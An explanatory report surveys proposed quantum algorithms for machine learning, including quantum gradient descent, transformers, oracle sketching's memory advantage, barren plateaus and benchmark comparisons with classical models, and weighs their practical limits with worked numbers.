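*Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that is closer to ordinary practice because it imitates gradient descent and returns weights. Gradient descent is hard to run on a quantum computer because each update depends nonlinearly on the weights, while quantum gates act linearly on amplitudes.

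The algorithm handles nonlinear update rules by treating products of weights as extra variables. Suppose the rule for a weight w is to subtract 0.1w² at each step. If w² counts as a variable of its own, the rule is linear. The new variable needs an update rule too, which involves w³ and w⁴, so these become variables as well. The list never ends, so the algorithm has to cut it off. It then writes all T training steps as one large system of linear equations and solves it with a version of HHL.

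For a model with n weights, the running time is T or T² multiplied by a power of log n, depending on how well the training behaves. The proof requires three things:

- **Sparsity.** Most weights are zero, and each weight interacts directly with only a few others.
- **Dissipation.** Small disturbances shrink as training goes on. Otherwise the error from cutting off the list grows out of control.
- **Small learning rates.** Each step changes the weights only slightly.

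Liu and colleagues tested these conditions by simulating the training of an image classifier with 7 million weights. They first trained it in the usual way and kept the largest 10% of the weights. The error estimate fell at first, then grew exponentially, so they proposed reading out the weights and reloading them every 100 steps. This restarts the error from zero but loses some accuracy. For a model with 103 million weights, they only checked whether the mathematical conditions for dissipation looked similar.

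Reading out the weights is a serious weakness. If a tenth of the weights survive, the number to read out still grows in proportion to n, not log n. For a model with 103 million weights, that is about 10 million numbers, while log<sub>2</sub> of 103 million is about 27. The running time stays close to logarithmic only if the number of surviving weights hardly grows as models get larger.

Developers usually train language models with nearly all their weights in use. Some models activate only part of the network for each word, but their full set of weights isn't sparse. Liu and colleagues didn't test language models, but they expect them to behave like their image models. They also acknowledge that their speedup is over standard gradient descent, and that another classical method might be as fast as their quantum algorithm.

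### Running a transformer

Language models use an architecture called the transformer. Its central operation, attention, compares each word fragment, or token, with the others to calculate how much each one matters for the next prediction. *Quantum linear algebra is all you need for Transformer architectures* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents quantum versions of attention and the other parts of a transformer layer. The algorithm starts from already trained weights, so it could speed up the use of a model but not its training.

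For one layer and one prediction, a classical computer takes about Nd + d² steps, where N is the number of tokens in the input and each token is represented by d numbers. The quantum algorithm uses the encoded inputs about d × (log N)² × α² × (log 1/δ)² times, where δ is the precision of the encoding and α measures how much the matrices have to be scaled down to fit into a quantum circuit. The gain comes from N appearing only inside a logarithm.

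That gain is smaller than it looks. With a million tokens, d = 10,000 and a final error of 10%, the classical formula gives about 10 billion steps. The theorem requires a δ of about 10<sup>−30</sup>, so the quantum formula gives about 19 billion uses of the inputs, even in the ideal case where α is 1. With a billion tokens, the quantum computer would need about 200 times fewer steps, but each step would be far slower.

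The scaling factor α could remove even this advantage. The general method of encoding a matrix with QRAM makes α equal to the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. If the squared entries in each token's list sum to 1, α² equals N, the number of tokens, and the quantum computation required again grows in proportion to N. Guo and colleagues report numerical evidence from several open-source language models that supports more favourable assumptions, but the advantage depends on finding encodings that keep α small.

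Real models also have dozens of layers. A classical computer stores the results of one layer and reuses them in the next. A quantum computer can't copy an unknown state, so it has to rerun the earlier layer each time the later one uses its output, and the number of runs multiplies with each layer. If each layer required 100 runs of the one before it, running the third layer once would take 10,000 runs of the first. The tutorial *Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) still states the theorem for a single block with one attention mechanism, whereas real models run many such mechanisms side by side.

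### Search and reinforcement learning

Spiropulu and Neven list data search and the detection of rare events as possible uses of Grover's algorithm. Its quadratic speedup wouldn't make it practical to train a network by trying every setting of its weights. A network with a billion one-bit weights has 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> settings, and Grover's algorithm would still need about 2<sup>500,000,000</sup> steps to search them. Gradient descent works because it avoids that search. For smaller searches, the main problem is still the long break-even times of quadratic speedups.

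In reinforcement learning, an AI system improves by trial and error, which requires estimating how well each strategy does on average. Estimating a win rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes roughly a million trials on a classical computer. A quantum method called amplitude estimation needs about a thousand, again a quadratic speedup. But the quantum computer has to run the trials in superposition, so it must simulate both the environment and the player. That is possible in principle for a board game but not for a robot in a kitchen or an agent browsing the live web.

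The player may also be a large neural network. One pass through a network with a billion weights takes about a billion multiplications. A future quantum computer would need 26 hours for that at the 10,500 multiplications per second that Hoefler and colleagues calculated, so a thousand single-pass trials would take three years. An A100 chip could do the million classical trials they would replace in about five seconds at its peak rate. Spiropulu and Neven consider it plausible that AI with a quantum computer will one day beat purely classical AI at chess or Go, but a quadratic speedup on such a machine wouldn't be enough.

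### Decoded quantum interferometry

The most promising newer optimisation method is decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), which Stephen Jordan, Noah Shutty, Mary Wootters and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses interference to make good solutions more likely, and turns the hard part of the task into a problem from error correction:

1. The computer prepares a superposition of error patterns for an error-correcting code that matches the optimisation problem.
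2. It runs a decoder to identify each error pattern from the traces it leaves in the code. This lets the computer erase leftover information that would prevent interference.
3. It applies a Fourier transform. Each possible solution now has an amplitude that depends on how many conditions it satisfies, so a measurement probably gives a good one.

The method finds better solutions when the decoder can correct more errors, so it works best on problems whose matching code has a fast, powerful decoder.

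The clearest example is optimal polynomial intersection, the task of finding a polynomial whose values fall inside as many given sets as possible. Suppose the polynomial has a tenth as many coefficients as there are sets, and each set contains half of the possible values. A standard classical method chooses the coefficients so that a tenth of the values fall inside their sets, and half of the rest do so by chance, for a total of 55%. DQI reaches about 72%. No known efficient classical algorithm does as well, but nobody has proved that none exists.

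Tomašev and colleagues describe this problem as one of the few for which researchers have worked out a quantum application in detail. Spiropulu and Neven list DQI as a possible tool for training models. But there is no known code with a good decoder that matches the problem of training a neural network, so DQI's results don't apply to it.

### Advantages other than speed

Some recent theorems avoid the problem of slow quantum gates because they concern resources other than time. In 2024, Dar Gilboa and colleagues proved that computers holding different parts of a model or data set can sometimes do inference and gradient-based training with exponentially less communication if they exchange quantum states. Large language models already train across several data centres, so communication is a constraint. The saving would require links that carry quantum states reliably, and it wouldn't reduce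 the arithmetic within each centre. Quantum oracle sketching, a 2026 method, provably saves memory instead.

Tomašev and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof that quantum computers can learn to generate some kinds of data that classical computers can't produce efficiently. The result shows that a quantum model can be both trainable and hard to simulate, which had been in doubt. Spiropulu and Neven acknowledge that nobody has yet shown a practical advantage in generating images, video or other familiar patterns.

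| AI task | Proved gain | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Solving linear equations, as in regression | Exponential, under standard assumptions | Fast loading, a sparse and well-conditioned matrix, and only a summary as output |
| Recommendations and principal component analysis on low-rank data | Polynomial over known classical methods; the exponential gain is gone | Cheap QRAM |
| Predictions from very wide, deep networks | Time logarithmic in the number of examples, but classical sampling may match it | Cheap QRAM, nearly fixed features and yes-or-no answers |
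| Gradient descent on sparse models | Time nearly logarithmic in the number of weights | Few surviving weights, shrinking disturbances and small learning rates |
| Running one transformer layer | Time nearly logarithmic in the number of tokens | Trained weights and encodings with a small scaling factor |
| Search and detection of rare events | Quadratic | A fast quantum test for each item |
| Estimating rewards in reinforcement learning | Quadratic | An environment that the quantum computer can simulate |
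| Optimal polynomial intersection with DQI | Better solutions than known efficient classical methods find | A matching code with a powerful decoder |
| Distributed inference and training | Exponentially less communication on some tasks | Reliable quantum links between sites |

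## The 2026 proof of a quantum memory advantage in learning

A small quantum computer can learn some simple patterns from ordinary data with exponentially less memory than any classical computer that sees the same number of samples. Zhao and colleagues proved this in April 2026 for linear classifiers, principal component analysis and systems of linear equations. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, doesn't need quantum random access memory (QRAM). The proof is the strongest theoretical result so far for quantum learning from ordinary data, but the advantage is in memory, not time, and the proof doesn't cover language models.

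Several of the researchers, including Hartmut Neven, work at Google's quantum laboratory. Two others, Hsin-Yuan Huang and John Preskill, belong to the founding team of the neutral-atom start-up Oratomic (2026), which launched a few days before the paper came out. Their stake is a reason to treat their claims about usefulness with care, though it doesn't affect whether the theorems are true.

### How quantum oracle sketching works

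Most quantum learning algorithms need an oracle, an operation that looks up data for many positions in superposition. Quantum oracle sketching builds an approximate oracle from samples that arrive one at a time.

Take a table of 1,000 film reviews, each marked positive or negative. The oracle should flip the sign of the amplitude of every negative review. If one pictures the amplitude as an arrow, turning it by 180 degrees flips its sign. The computer does this gradually:

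1. It prepares a superposition of the 1,000 positions, which takes ten qubits.
2. A randomly chosen review arrives with its position and its mark. If the mark is negative, the computer turns the amplitude of that position by 1.8 degrees and leaves all the others alone. If the mark is positive, it does nothing.
3. It discards the review and waits for the next one.
4. After 100,000 samples, each review has turned up about 100 times. The amplitudes of the negative ones have turned by about 100 × 1.8 = 180 degrees.

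The count for each review typically varies by about 10 by chance, so the angles are off by about 18 degrees. With ten million samples and turns of 0.018 degrees, the typical error falls to 1.8 degrees.

Random data would normally ruin a superposition. If the computer applied arbitrary small operations chosen by random samples, the error could scale as N²/M, where N is the number of entries and M the number of samples. A single lookup would then need about N² samples, which would remove any advantage. In oracle sketching, each sample affects only its own entry, so errors in different entries don't compound, and the error scales only as N/M.

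Zhao and colleagues extended the method to lists of numbers, sparse matrices, and noisy or correlated data. If the stream repeats each sample several times, the computer needs proportionally more samples.

### Why the number of samples grows with the square of the number of queries

The rotations act directly on the state the algorithm is using, so they do not create an oracle that the computer could reuse. Each further lookup, or query, requires a new batch of samples.

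If an algorithm makes Q queries and can tolerate a total error of ε, each query can contribute an error of only ε/Q. Achieving that takes about N × Q/ε samples per query, or about N × Q²/ε for all Q queries, so ten queries need 100 times as many samples as one. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this scaling. They attribute it to the rule that a probability is the square of an amplitude's size.

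Because of the square, oracle sketching is useful only for algorithms that beat classical ones by more than a quadratic factor in the number of queries. Grover's search would not benefit. It makes about √N queries, so it would need about N² samples, whereas a classical computer watching the same stream would probably come across the right entry after about N.

### Getting a model out

With these oracles, the computer can run an algorithm derived from HHL, a quantum algorithm for solving linear equations. For film reviews, the result is a quantum state whose amplitudes are the weights of a linear classifier, one for each word. The classifier adds up the weights of the words in a review and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero.

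Reading out every weight would take far too many measurements, so Zhao and colleagues use a technique called classical shadows. The quantum computer prepares the same state repeatedly, measures it in a different random way each time and records the results. An ordinary computer can later use this record to estimate many properties of the state. Standard versions of the technique lose the sign of the total, which a classifier needs, so the researchers added a qubit that makes the state interfere with a reference and preserves the sign.

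The record is a small classical model that can label any number of new reviews. It is consistent with Holevo's bound because it doesn't contain the full list of weights. It is reliable only for reviews that have few nonzero features and aren't too close to the dividing line between the two groups.

### What the theorems establish

For a linear system with N unknowns, the quantum computer needs about N samples and a number of qubits that grows as a power of log N. With that many samples, a classical machine can't do the same job if its memory is limited to about N<sup>0.99</sup>, or to N raised to any other power below 1. Similar theorems hold for classification and principal component analysis, where the memory depends on the number of features, D, and the number of samples depends on the number of items, N.

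The data has to meet conditions much like those Aaronson listed for HHL. It must be sparse and, for linear systems and classification, well-conditioned. For principal component analysis, the user needs a rough initial guess at the main pattern, which has to stand out clearly from the next one.

These theorems concern a fixed data set. Zhao and colleagues proved a stronger result for data that keeps changing while the right answer stays nearly the same, as when reviewers start using different words to express the same praise or complaints. The quantum computer still needs only about N samples. A classical machine with memory up to D<sup>0.99</sup> (or N<sup>0.99</sup> for linear systems) needs a number of samples that grows faster than any fixed power of N, and correspondingly more time.

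That proof relies on a result called an XOR lemma. If someone can guess each of ten bits correctly 60% of the time, their chance of correctly guessing whether the number of 1s is odd is only about 50.000005%. By a similar effect, a classical machine with too little memory learns almost nothing from each version of the data before the next version replaces it.

### Why the proof needs no unproved assumption

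Zhao and colleagues base their proof on how much information a machine can carry, so they don't need to assume, as the case for quantum factoring does, that nobody will find a fast classical method.

In their hard cases, each useful piece of information is scattered across blocks of N noisy samples, so the machine has to remember something from one block to make sense of the next. A machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits across each boundary. M samples contain about M/N blocks, so it can carry about S × M/N bits in total. If the problem requires Q<sub>C</sub> classical queries, this total has to be at least about Q<sub>C</sub>, which gives

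M × S ≥ N × Q<sub>C</sub>,

apart from a constant factor. The quantum computer uses about N × Q² samples. A classical machine given the same number therefore needs at least about Q<sub>C</sub>/Q² bits of memory.

The researchers applied this to Forrelation, a problem about how well lists of data match after a Fourier transform. A quantum computer can solve a suitable version with a fixed number of queries, while a classical computer needs almost N. They then showed how to rewrite the problem as a linear system, a classification task or a principal component analysis. A classical machine that could do any of these with little memory could therefore also solve Forrelation with little memory.

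The argument doesn't limit the classical machine's running time or choice of algorithm. It would hold even if classical computers were as fast as quantum ones at everything. For fixed data, however, it does limit the number of samples. By the formula, a machine that sees a thousand times as many samples might need only a thousandth of the memory. One classical method for linear systems uses very little memory, but it is extremely slow.

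The advantage also ends once the classical machine has memory roughly proportional to the size of the data, because it can then store all the data and simulate the small quantum computer.

Since the hard cases are artificial, the theorems don't show that film reviews are hard for a classical computer with little memory. Zhao and colleagues point out that their quantum algorithm works on any data that meets the conditions, and that a classical method with the same guarantee would have to handle the hard cases too. That is fair for general-purpose methods, but a method that works only on real reviews could still do well with little memory.

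### The tests on film reviews and blood cells

The researchers tested whether the same gap appears in real data by comparing methods on Internet Movie Database reviews, newsgroup posts, a drug-discovery data set, and the gene activity of about 68,000 single blood cells. Each method had to classify one arbitrary item or place it along the main pattern of variation.

They estimated that the quantum method would need fewer than 60 logical qubits. Classical streaming programs, which discard each sample after use, needed about ten thousand times as much memory to reach the same performance. Methods that store the whole data set, in QRAM or as a classical sparse matrix, needed about a million times as much. The comparison counts one logical qubit as one stored number.

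The researchers calculated the quantum result on a classical computer, without using a quantum computer or simulating one with 60 qubits. Their theorems guarantee that the quantum method reaches the exact solution if it gets enough samples, so they computed that solution and used its accuracy as the quantum result. They calculated the number of qubits from a formula. In separate simulations, they built small oracles from random data and found that the number of samples needed grew as the theory predicts.

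Suppose a collection has 100,000 reviews and 400,000 different words and phrases, the most common of which appears in 60,000 reviews. By the formula, the quantum classifier would need 59 logical qubits, while a streaming program that keeps one weight for each word or phrase would have to store 400,000 numbers. Doubling all three figures for the collection would add only three qubits.

The classical baselines were reasonable but general-purpose. The main one, feature hashing, saves memory by giving random groups of words a single shared weight. Zhao and colleagues also tried two programs that pick out the most informative words as they learn. These were up to 7 percentage points more accurate than feature hashing at intermediate memory sizes, but only 0.2 points more accurate at the largest, and they still needed far more memory than the quantum method. The researchers did not compare the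 quantum method with methods designed for a particular data set, which they left to future work.

At this scale the saving has no practical value. The 400,000 numbers in the example take up 1.6 megabytes at four bytes each. Even a million numbers for each of 60 qubits would take up only about 240 megabytes, which fits easily in a phone. Sixty good logical qubits don't exist yet. Huang thinks they could by the end of the decade, according to *Теоретики доказали преимущества квантовых компьютеров в системах ИИ* on the Russian news site Rambler.

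### How long the data would take to load

The computer has to process every sample, so its running time grows at least in proportion to the number of samples. A trillion samples would take about 12 days at one microsecond each and about 32 years at one millisecond each.

The slower figure is closer to what current designs could do. Rotating the amplitude of one entry among a trillion requires checking all 40 bits of the entry's address, which takes roughly 40 Toffoli gates. At 25 microseconds per gate, the rate in Gidney's design for breaking RSA, that comes to one millisecond. An A100 chip could read that many short samples in seconds. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that classical computers with enough memory may be faster in practice. They hope to shorten the loading time by applying many rotations in parallel, since the order of the rotations mostly doesn't matter.

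A useful calculation would also need many more samples than the data has entries. *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (Gülbahar, 2026) restates the guarantee for a simple table of N yes-or-no values, where limiting the error in one query to ε takes at most about 20 × N/ε samples. For a table of a million entries, ten queries with a total error of 0.1 would take 20 billion samples. At 20 Toffoli gates per sample, the computer would need about 400 billion reliable operations, 40 times as many as Quantinuum plans for its 2029 machine. Loading the data would take almost four months. Fewer samples might be enough in practice, but an ordinary computer can store the whole table in 125 kilobytes. The small number of qubits therefore makes the method look much closer to practical use than it is.

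Amit Hagar's *Quantum Computers Could Revolutionize AI* mainly criticizes the paper for proving a form of compression for a machine that nobody has built. Hagar also objects to the researchers' statement that they extrapolated to larger machines "while ignoring the exponential runtime overhead". The current version of the paper instead refers to a running time of about N. Both descriptions are correct, because N is exponential in the number of qubits but proportional to the amount of data.

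### Whether memory is the bottleneck

Haimeng Zhao's *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, published in Quantum Frontiers, answers the objection about speed by arguing that memory often limits the use of data. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN produces petabytes of data an hour, and physicists keep perhaps one event in 100,000 because they can't store the rest. A quantum computer could learn from all the events as they happened. A classical machine without enough memory would have to repeat the experiment many times.

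Collider experiments are the best kind of case for the method because they permanently discard data. Vedran Dunjko of Leiden University also thinks they could benefit, according to Rambler, but warns that far from all AI tasks could move to quantum computers. Speed remains a problem because one petabyte an hour is about 280 gigabytes a second, more than 2,000 times the rate at which Hoefler and colleagues expected a future quantum computer to take in data. Physicists would also have to choose the type of analysis beforehand, since they couldn't go back to the discarded events.

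Zhao also says that a quantum computer with 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but that it would need data and processing time on the same scale. Loading even 10<sup>30</sup> samples at a nanosecond each would take about 30 trillion years.

Developers of general AI face a different memory problem. They keep their training data, which is cheap to store because a trillion four-byte numbers fit on one large hard drive. But they run short of the fast memory on the chips, which holds a model's weights and intermediate results. The theorems don't show how to train a deep network with less of this memory. A language model also has to recall an enormous number of separate facts, and by Holevo's bound a few dozen qubits can't hold them.

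Zhao accepts that the results don't imply any immediate use for large language models. He compares quantum AI today with classical machine learning before deep learning, when researchers relied on methods such as linear classifiers because they lacked the computing power to experiment freely. Deep learning followed, but the comparison gives no reason to expect a similar advantage from a quantum version of it.

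### Later tests and extensions

The most direct practical study is *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026), by Stefano Markidis of KTH in Stockholm. Markidis points out that the quantum state has to survive the entire stream, including any waiting time between samples, and that each new sample has to control a calculation already in progress. Most quantum computers instead run programs that users submit in advance. A classical computer can prepare the rotations beforehand, which avoids this problem, but it then has to store the resulting circuit, so the proven memory advantage no longer applies.

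Markidis simulated this version on 32 artificial DNA sequences from four families, with the task of finding another member of the same family. With one query, 8,192 samples gave 99% accuracy, although the sequences contained about 16,000 short segments to sample from. The similarity scores were still slightly wrong, so an application may need fewer samples than an accurate oracle does. The simulation also supported the square law, since going from two queries to eight with the total number of samples fixed at 32,768 raised the error by a factor of 16, from 0.097% to 1.54%.

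The circuits were far too long for present machines. For a smaller problem with nine qubits and 1,024 samples, even the shortened versions were about 420,000 to 960,000 layers deep. The unshortened versions used about 1,000 two-qubit gates per sample. A design with spare qubits could probably use much shorter circuits.

*Four Ways to Stream* (Voronova, 2026) later examined when quantum memory helps. In one task, a computer must answer questions about a long list of bits after reading it. The computer can answer one question from a quantum state of very few qubits, but measuring the state destroys it, so answering m questions from a single stored state takes a number of qubits proportional to m. If the data keeps arriving, the computer can rebuild the state between questions and still use few qubits. Voronova also proved that quantum memory gives no exponential saving on some problems about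 networks, even when the data arrives in random order.

Gülbahar applied oracle sketching to sensor networks in which the map showing which sensors are neighbours arrives only after the readings are gone. The task is to estimate how often neighbours disagree. For N sensors, the quantum memory grows as log N, while a classical computer needs at least on the order of √N bits. If the map comes first, a classical computer can follow a small sample of neighbours, and its memory also grows only as log N. Gülbahar doesn't claim a near-term hardware gain, and the advantage would appear only in very large networks. One version of the test uses 112 copies of the quantum state, which would take over 2,000 qubits for a million sensors, while √N is only 1,000.

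Zhao and colleagues suggest that memory advantages might survive for problems whose exponential speedups dequantisation has removed. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026), from JPMorganChase, offers some support. It proves that on certain dense linear systems, classical sampling methods need almost the fourth power of the number of queries a quantum computer makes. The language model GPT-6.1 Sol found the central proof.

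A quartic gap is larger than the quadratic one that oracle sketching needs, so a memory advantage looks possible, but it would require many samples. In these systems, a matrix with N rows has N² entries, and the quantum algorithm makes about √N queries. By the square law, the algorithm would need about N² × N = N³ samples. A matrix with 10,000 rows takes up 400 megabytes, and processing it would take a trillion samples, or 32 years at one millisecond per sample.

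Researchers have so far tested oracle sketching only on classical computers. The closest hardware results are the 12-qubit memory experiment by Kretschmer and colleagues and another team's trapped-ion run of a different quantum streaming algorithm.

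## Experiments with quantum learning on ordinary and quantum data

On ordinary data such as text, images and medical records, quantum models have mostly matched or fallen short of classical ones, usually in small simulated tests. The evidence for a quantum advantage is stronger on data from quantum systems, where a quantum computer can learn from far fewer measurements. Quantum computers could also help AI indirectly by producing training data for models of molecules and materials, but many steps separate a better molecular model from faster progress towards general AI.

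### How a variational model learns

Most experiments use variational models, also called quantum neural networks, because small versions can run without error correction. The rotation angles of their gates play the part of a neural network's weights. Training a model to diagnose a disease, for example, would go as follows:

1. The quantum computer encodes a patient's record, often by rotating each qubit by an angle that depends on one number, such as blood pressure.
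2. It applies a circuit of gates with adjustable angles.
3. It measures one or more qubits. The average over many runs gives the prediction.
4. A classical computer compares the prediction with the correct diagnosis and works out how to change each angle to reduce the error.
5. The two computers repeat these steps until the error stops falling.

The fourth step requires the slope of the error with respect to every angle. In a classical network, one backward pass computes the slopes for all the weights and takes only a few times as long as a prediction. The usual quantum method runs the circuit at two settings of each angle and compares the results. With 1,000 angles and 1,000 repetitions at each setting, one update takes two million runs for a single patient's record.

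### Barren plateaus

In many variational models, the slopes shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grows. The error then barely changes in any direction, which researchers call a barren plateau. The number of runs needed to distinguish a slope from measurement noise is roughly one divided by the slope squared. If the typical slope is about one in a thousand with 20 qubits, measuring it for one angle takes about a million runs, or one second at a microsecond each. If the slope halves with every two qubits added, the same measurement at 50 qubits takes about 10<sup>15</sup> runs, or 34 years.

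Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, trace the problem to the size of the space in which these models work. The output depends on how well the quantum state lines up with the measurement, and in a space with exponentially many dimensions, two arbitrary directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Changing an angle therefore hardly affects the output. The designs researchers have found to avoid this, such as using few layers of gates, building in symmetries or starting with very small angles, all confine the important part of the calculation to a much smaller space.

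But a classical computer can often work in that smaller space too. For example, a circuit might have 100 qubits and three layers of gates between neighbours, with only one qubit measured at the end. The gates that can influence that qubit involve at most six qubits, so a classical computer can ignore the other 94 and track 64 amplitudes. Cerezo and colleagues examined 11 families of models that provably avoid barren plateaus and found a way to simulate each one classically. Some of the simulations need initial data from a quantum computer, but the training can then run on ordinary hardware.

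This is a pattern across known cases, with exceptions. Cerezo and colleagues constructed one from a cryptography problem, though they call it contrived. *Advantage for Discrete Variational Quantum Algorithms in Circuit Recompilation* (2025) gives another, which resembles guessing a hidden string of bits. A method that uses each result to choose its next test finds the answer quickly, while one that must plan all its measurements in advance needs exponentially many. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) argues that avoiding barren plateaus doesn't by itself make a model easy to simulate, but classical computers can simulate all of its plateau-free examples. According to the review *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (2026), the known exceptions are artificial circuits with no practical use in machine learning.

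The pattern also allows for smaller advantages. Some of the classical simulations are efficient in theory but could be too slow in practice. A quantum model might train well from a carefully chosen starting point even if most of its loss landscape is flat, but nobody can test this at scale until larger quantum computers exist.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a way around the training problem for fault-tolerant machines. A quantum computer can run a reversible version of any classical neural network, so developers could start from a trained network, add quantum gates that initially do nothing, and continue training. In principle the result should be at least as accurate as the original. But it would be enormously slower, so the added gates would have to improve the model greatly to be worthwhile.

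### Benchmarks against classical models

Published papers on quantum machine learning give a much more favorable impression than this theory does. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) examined 55 papers that mention one method outperforming another. About 40% reported that a quantum model beat a classical one, and only three reported the opposite.

Bowles and colleagues, who worked at the quantum computing company Xanadu, ran their own comparison of quantum and classical models. They chose 12 influential quantum models by a partly random procedure, tuned the settings of every quantum and classical model, and tested them on 160 small data sets from six kinds of task. Ordinary classical models, such as simple neural networks and support vector machines, performed better overall. Almost all the quantum models did particularly badly on the easiest task, in which a flat boundary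 separates the two groups. The quantum models also did not improve relative to the classical ones as the tasks became harder.

The researchers then removed entanglement from some of the models, which makes them easy to simulate at any size. Many did as well or better, though two of the stronger models got worse. The best quantum neural network, a hybrid with a quantum circuit between classical layers, did no worse without entanglement. Its success therefore seems to come from the classical layers rather than from anything a classical computer couldn't do.

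These tests show that small demonstrations give little reason to expect an advantage. They used at most 18 simulated qubits, so we can't infer from them how models with hundreds of reliable qubits would perform.

Publication bias could explain the contrast with the earlier papers. Bowles and colleagues imagine 100 researchers who each try 20 quantum models and publish only the best. In their example, classical models have a true average score of 0.65 and quantum models 0.55. Even if every researcher is honest, the published quantum models average 0.74, because each researcher has discarded 19 worse results.

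Later comparisons have mostly agreed with the benchmark. *Matched but Not Better* (2026) tested two quantum models on six sets of clinical data, using a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect predictions get 1. On average, the quantum support vector machine scored 0.006 below its closest classical equivalent, and the variational model scored 0.007 below the best classical one. Both differences could be due to chance. No quantum model significantly beat any classical model on any data set. In *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven pairs of models and found no overall quantum advantage in accuracy, stability or training time. They did think quantum models showed promise for controlling false positives.

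*Do We Really Need Quantum Machine Learning?* (2026) reports the opposite. Its quantum models classified handwritten digits more accurately than its classical ones, by a margin that grew with the amount of data. The digits come from MNIST, a collection that Bowles and colleagues consider a poor test for quantum models. Researchers usually have to shrink the images to fit a few qubits, and at four by four pixels, 70% of the test images also appear in the training set. Well-designed classical networks get about 99.4% of the full-sized digits right, which leaves little room for improvement. The survey *Quantum Circuit-Based Learning Models* (2026) points out that researchers still use different baselines, data sets and measures of success, which also makes such studies hard to compare.

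### Company demonstrations with language models

Researchers at the hardware maker IonQ reported in *Quantum Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Kim, Mei and colleagues, 2025) that a quantum circuit had improved the fine-tuning of a language model, with accuracy up to 3.14% higher than that of classical methods of comparable size. They started with a model of 110 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. They left those weights unchanged and added a small classifier that decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They had 512 labelled sentences for training and validation, and they simulated all the quantum circuits, of up to 18 qubits, on graphics chips.

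The size of the improvement depends on the comparison.

| Method | Adjustable values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector classifier | 296 | 89.56% |
| Neural network with no hidden layer | 1,538 | 91.05% |
| Best neural network classifier | 148,034 | 91.44% |
| Quantum hybrid, 14 qubits | 886 | 92.70% |
| Classical retraining of the whole model | about 110 million | 93.62% |

The hybrid's 3.14-point lead is over the support vector classifier. Its lead over the best neural network is only 1.26 points, or about 100 of the 8,192 test sentences, and ordinary retraining of the whole model beats the hybrid. The hybrid used far fewer adjustable values than the neural networks, but even the largest of those networks would add only about 0.1% to the size of the language model.

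The design is also only partly quantum, because its first stage imitates a quantum circuit but is meant to stay on classical hardware. When Kim and colleagues replaced that stage with an ordinary neural network, accuracy fell only to 92.13%. They report a trend towards higher accuracy with more qubits, but the best version had 14 qubits and the 18-qubit version scored 92.18%.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that, above 46 qubits, quantum hardware would use less energy than a graphics chip simulating the quantum circuit. But simulating the circuit is an extremely inefficient way to classify sentences, and a user would run a small neural network instead.

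In *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks*, Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues (2026) used a much larger language model and real quantum hardware. They removed eight of the 48 blocks in a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, about 16% of the total, and added a module with 145,281 adjustable values, built around 32 separate eight-qubit circuits. The altered model scored within about 1% of the original on their measure of text prediction. The team, most of whom work for Multiverse Computing, trained the circuits on classical computers, then ran them on a 156-qubit IBM chip while the model generated two passages of 15 tokens each.

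The control tests suggest that the quantum circuits contributed little. The module did better with its entangling gates switched off, and also with its circuits frozen at random angles, though each result comes from only one or two training runs. A classical network of the same size was a few percent better in nearly every comparison. Large language models can often lose whole blocks with little damage, which probably explains why such a small replacement worked. Amoussou and colleagues claim no quantum advantage. They wanted to find out whether such a hybrid could be built and run, and they showed that it could.

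### Learning from quantum data

Quantum computers have a clearer advantage when the data consists of quantum states, such as the output of a quantum sensor or another quantum computer. A conventional laboratory has to measure each state and keep only the results, which destroys most of the information. A quantum computer can store the states and process them before measuring them.

In *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments*, Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2022) tested how much it helps to measure two copies of an unknown quantum state jointly. Measuring whether a single qubit is 0 or 1 destroys information about the relative sign of its amplitudes, and measuring the sign destroys information about whether it is 0 or 1. A joint measurement can check whether two copies agree in both respects, which reveals how strongly the state shows each property. With joint measurements, the number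 of copies needed to predict a large set of such properties of an n-qubit state grows roughly in proportion to n. The researchers proved that for any method that measures the copies one at a time, the number must grow as 2<sup>n</sup>, which is about a million at 20 qubits, however much classical computing follows.

The demonstration used up to 40 qubits on a Google chip, enough for two copies of a 20-qubit state, and up to 1,300 gates. The advantage was substantial despite the chip's errors. Because the advantage is in the number of experiments needed, a faster classical computer can't remove it.

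But the chip prepared the unknown states itself, so the experiment didn't reveal anything new about nature. Tomašev and colleagues point out that most of today's quantum sensors rely on single particles or large groups of independent ones, while the biggest advantages need states of many particles. Someone would also have to transfer those states into a quantum computer without damaging them. Tomašev and colleagues consider it unclear which practical problems would benefit.

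Danaci, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits*, asked whether a similar advantage would hold on present hardware. In their task, a quantum state has an amplitude of the same size for every string of bits, with a hidden pattern in the amplitudes' signs. A secret key sorts the strings into pairs, and the learner has to name a pair and say whether its two signs match. A quantum computer that has learned the key from examples can compare the two signs by making the amplitudes interfere. Researchers who measure the states before they know the key can't do this, and have to reconstruct much of the pattern from many copies.

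With one common type of noise, the number of copies the best measure-first method needed grew roughly as 2.8<sup>n</sup>. For 30 qubits that is about 26 trillion copies, which would take around ten months to collect at one per microsecond. The team's estimates for 30 to 40 qubits range from hours to many years, depending on the noise and the key. The quantum computer needs only one copy for each answer, but because of errors it may be right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

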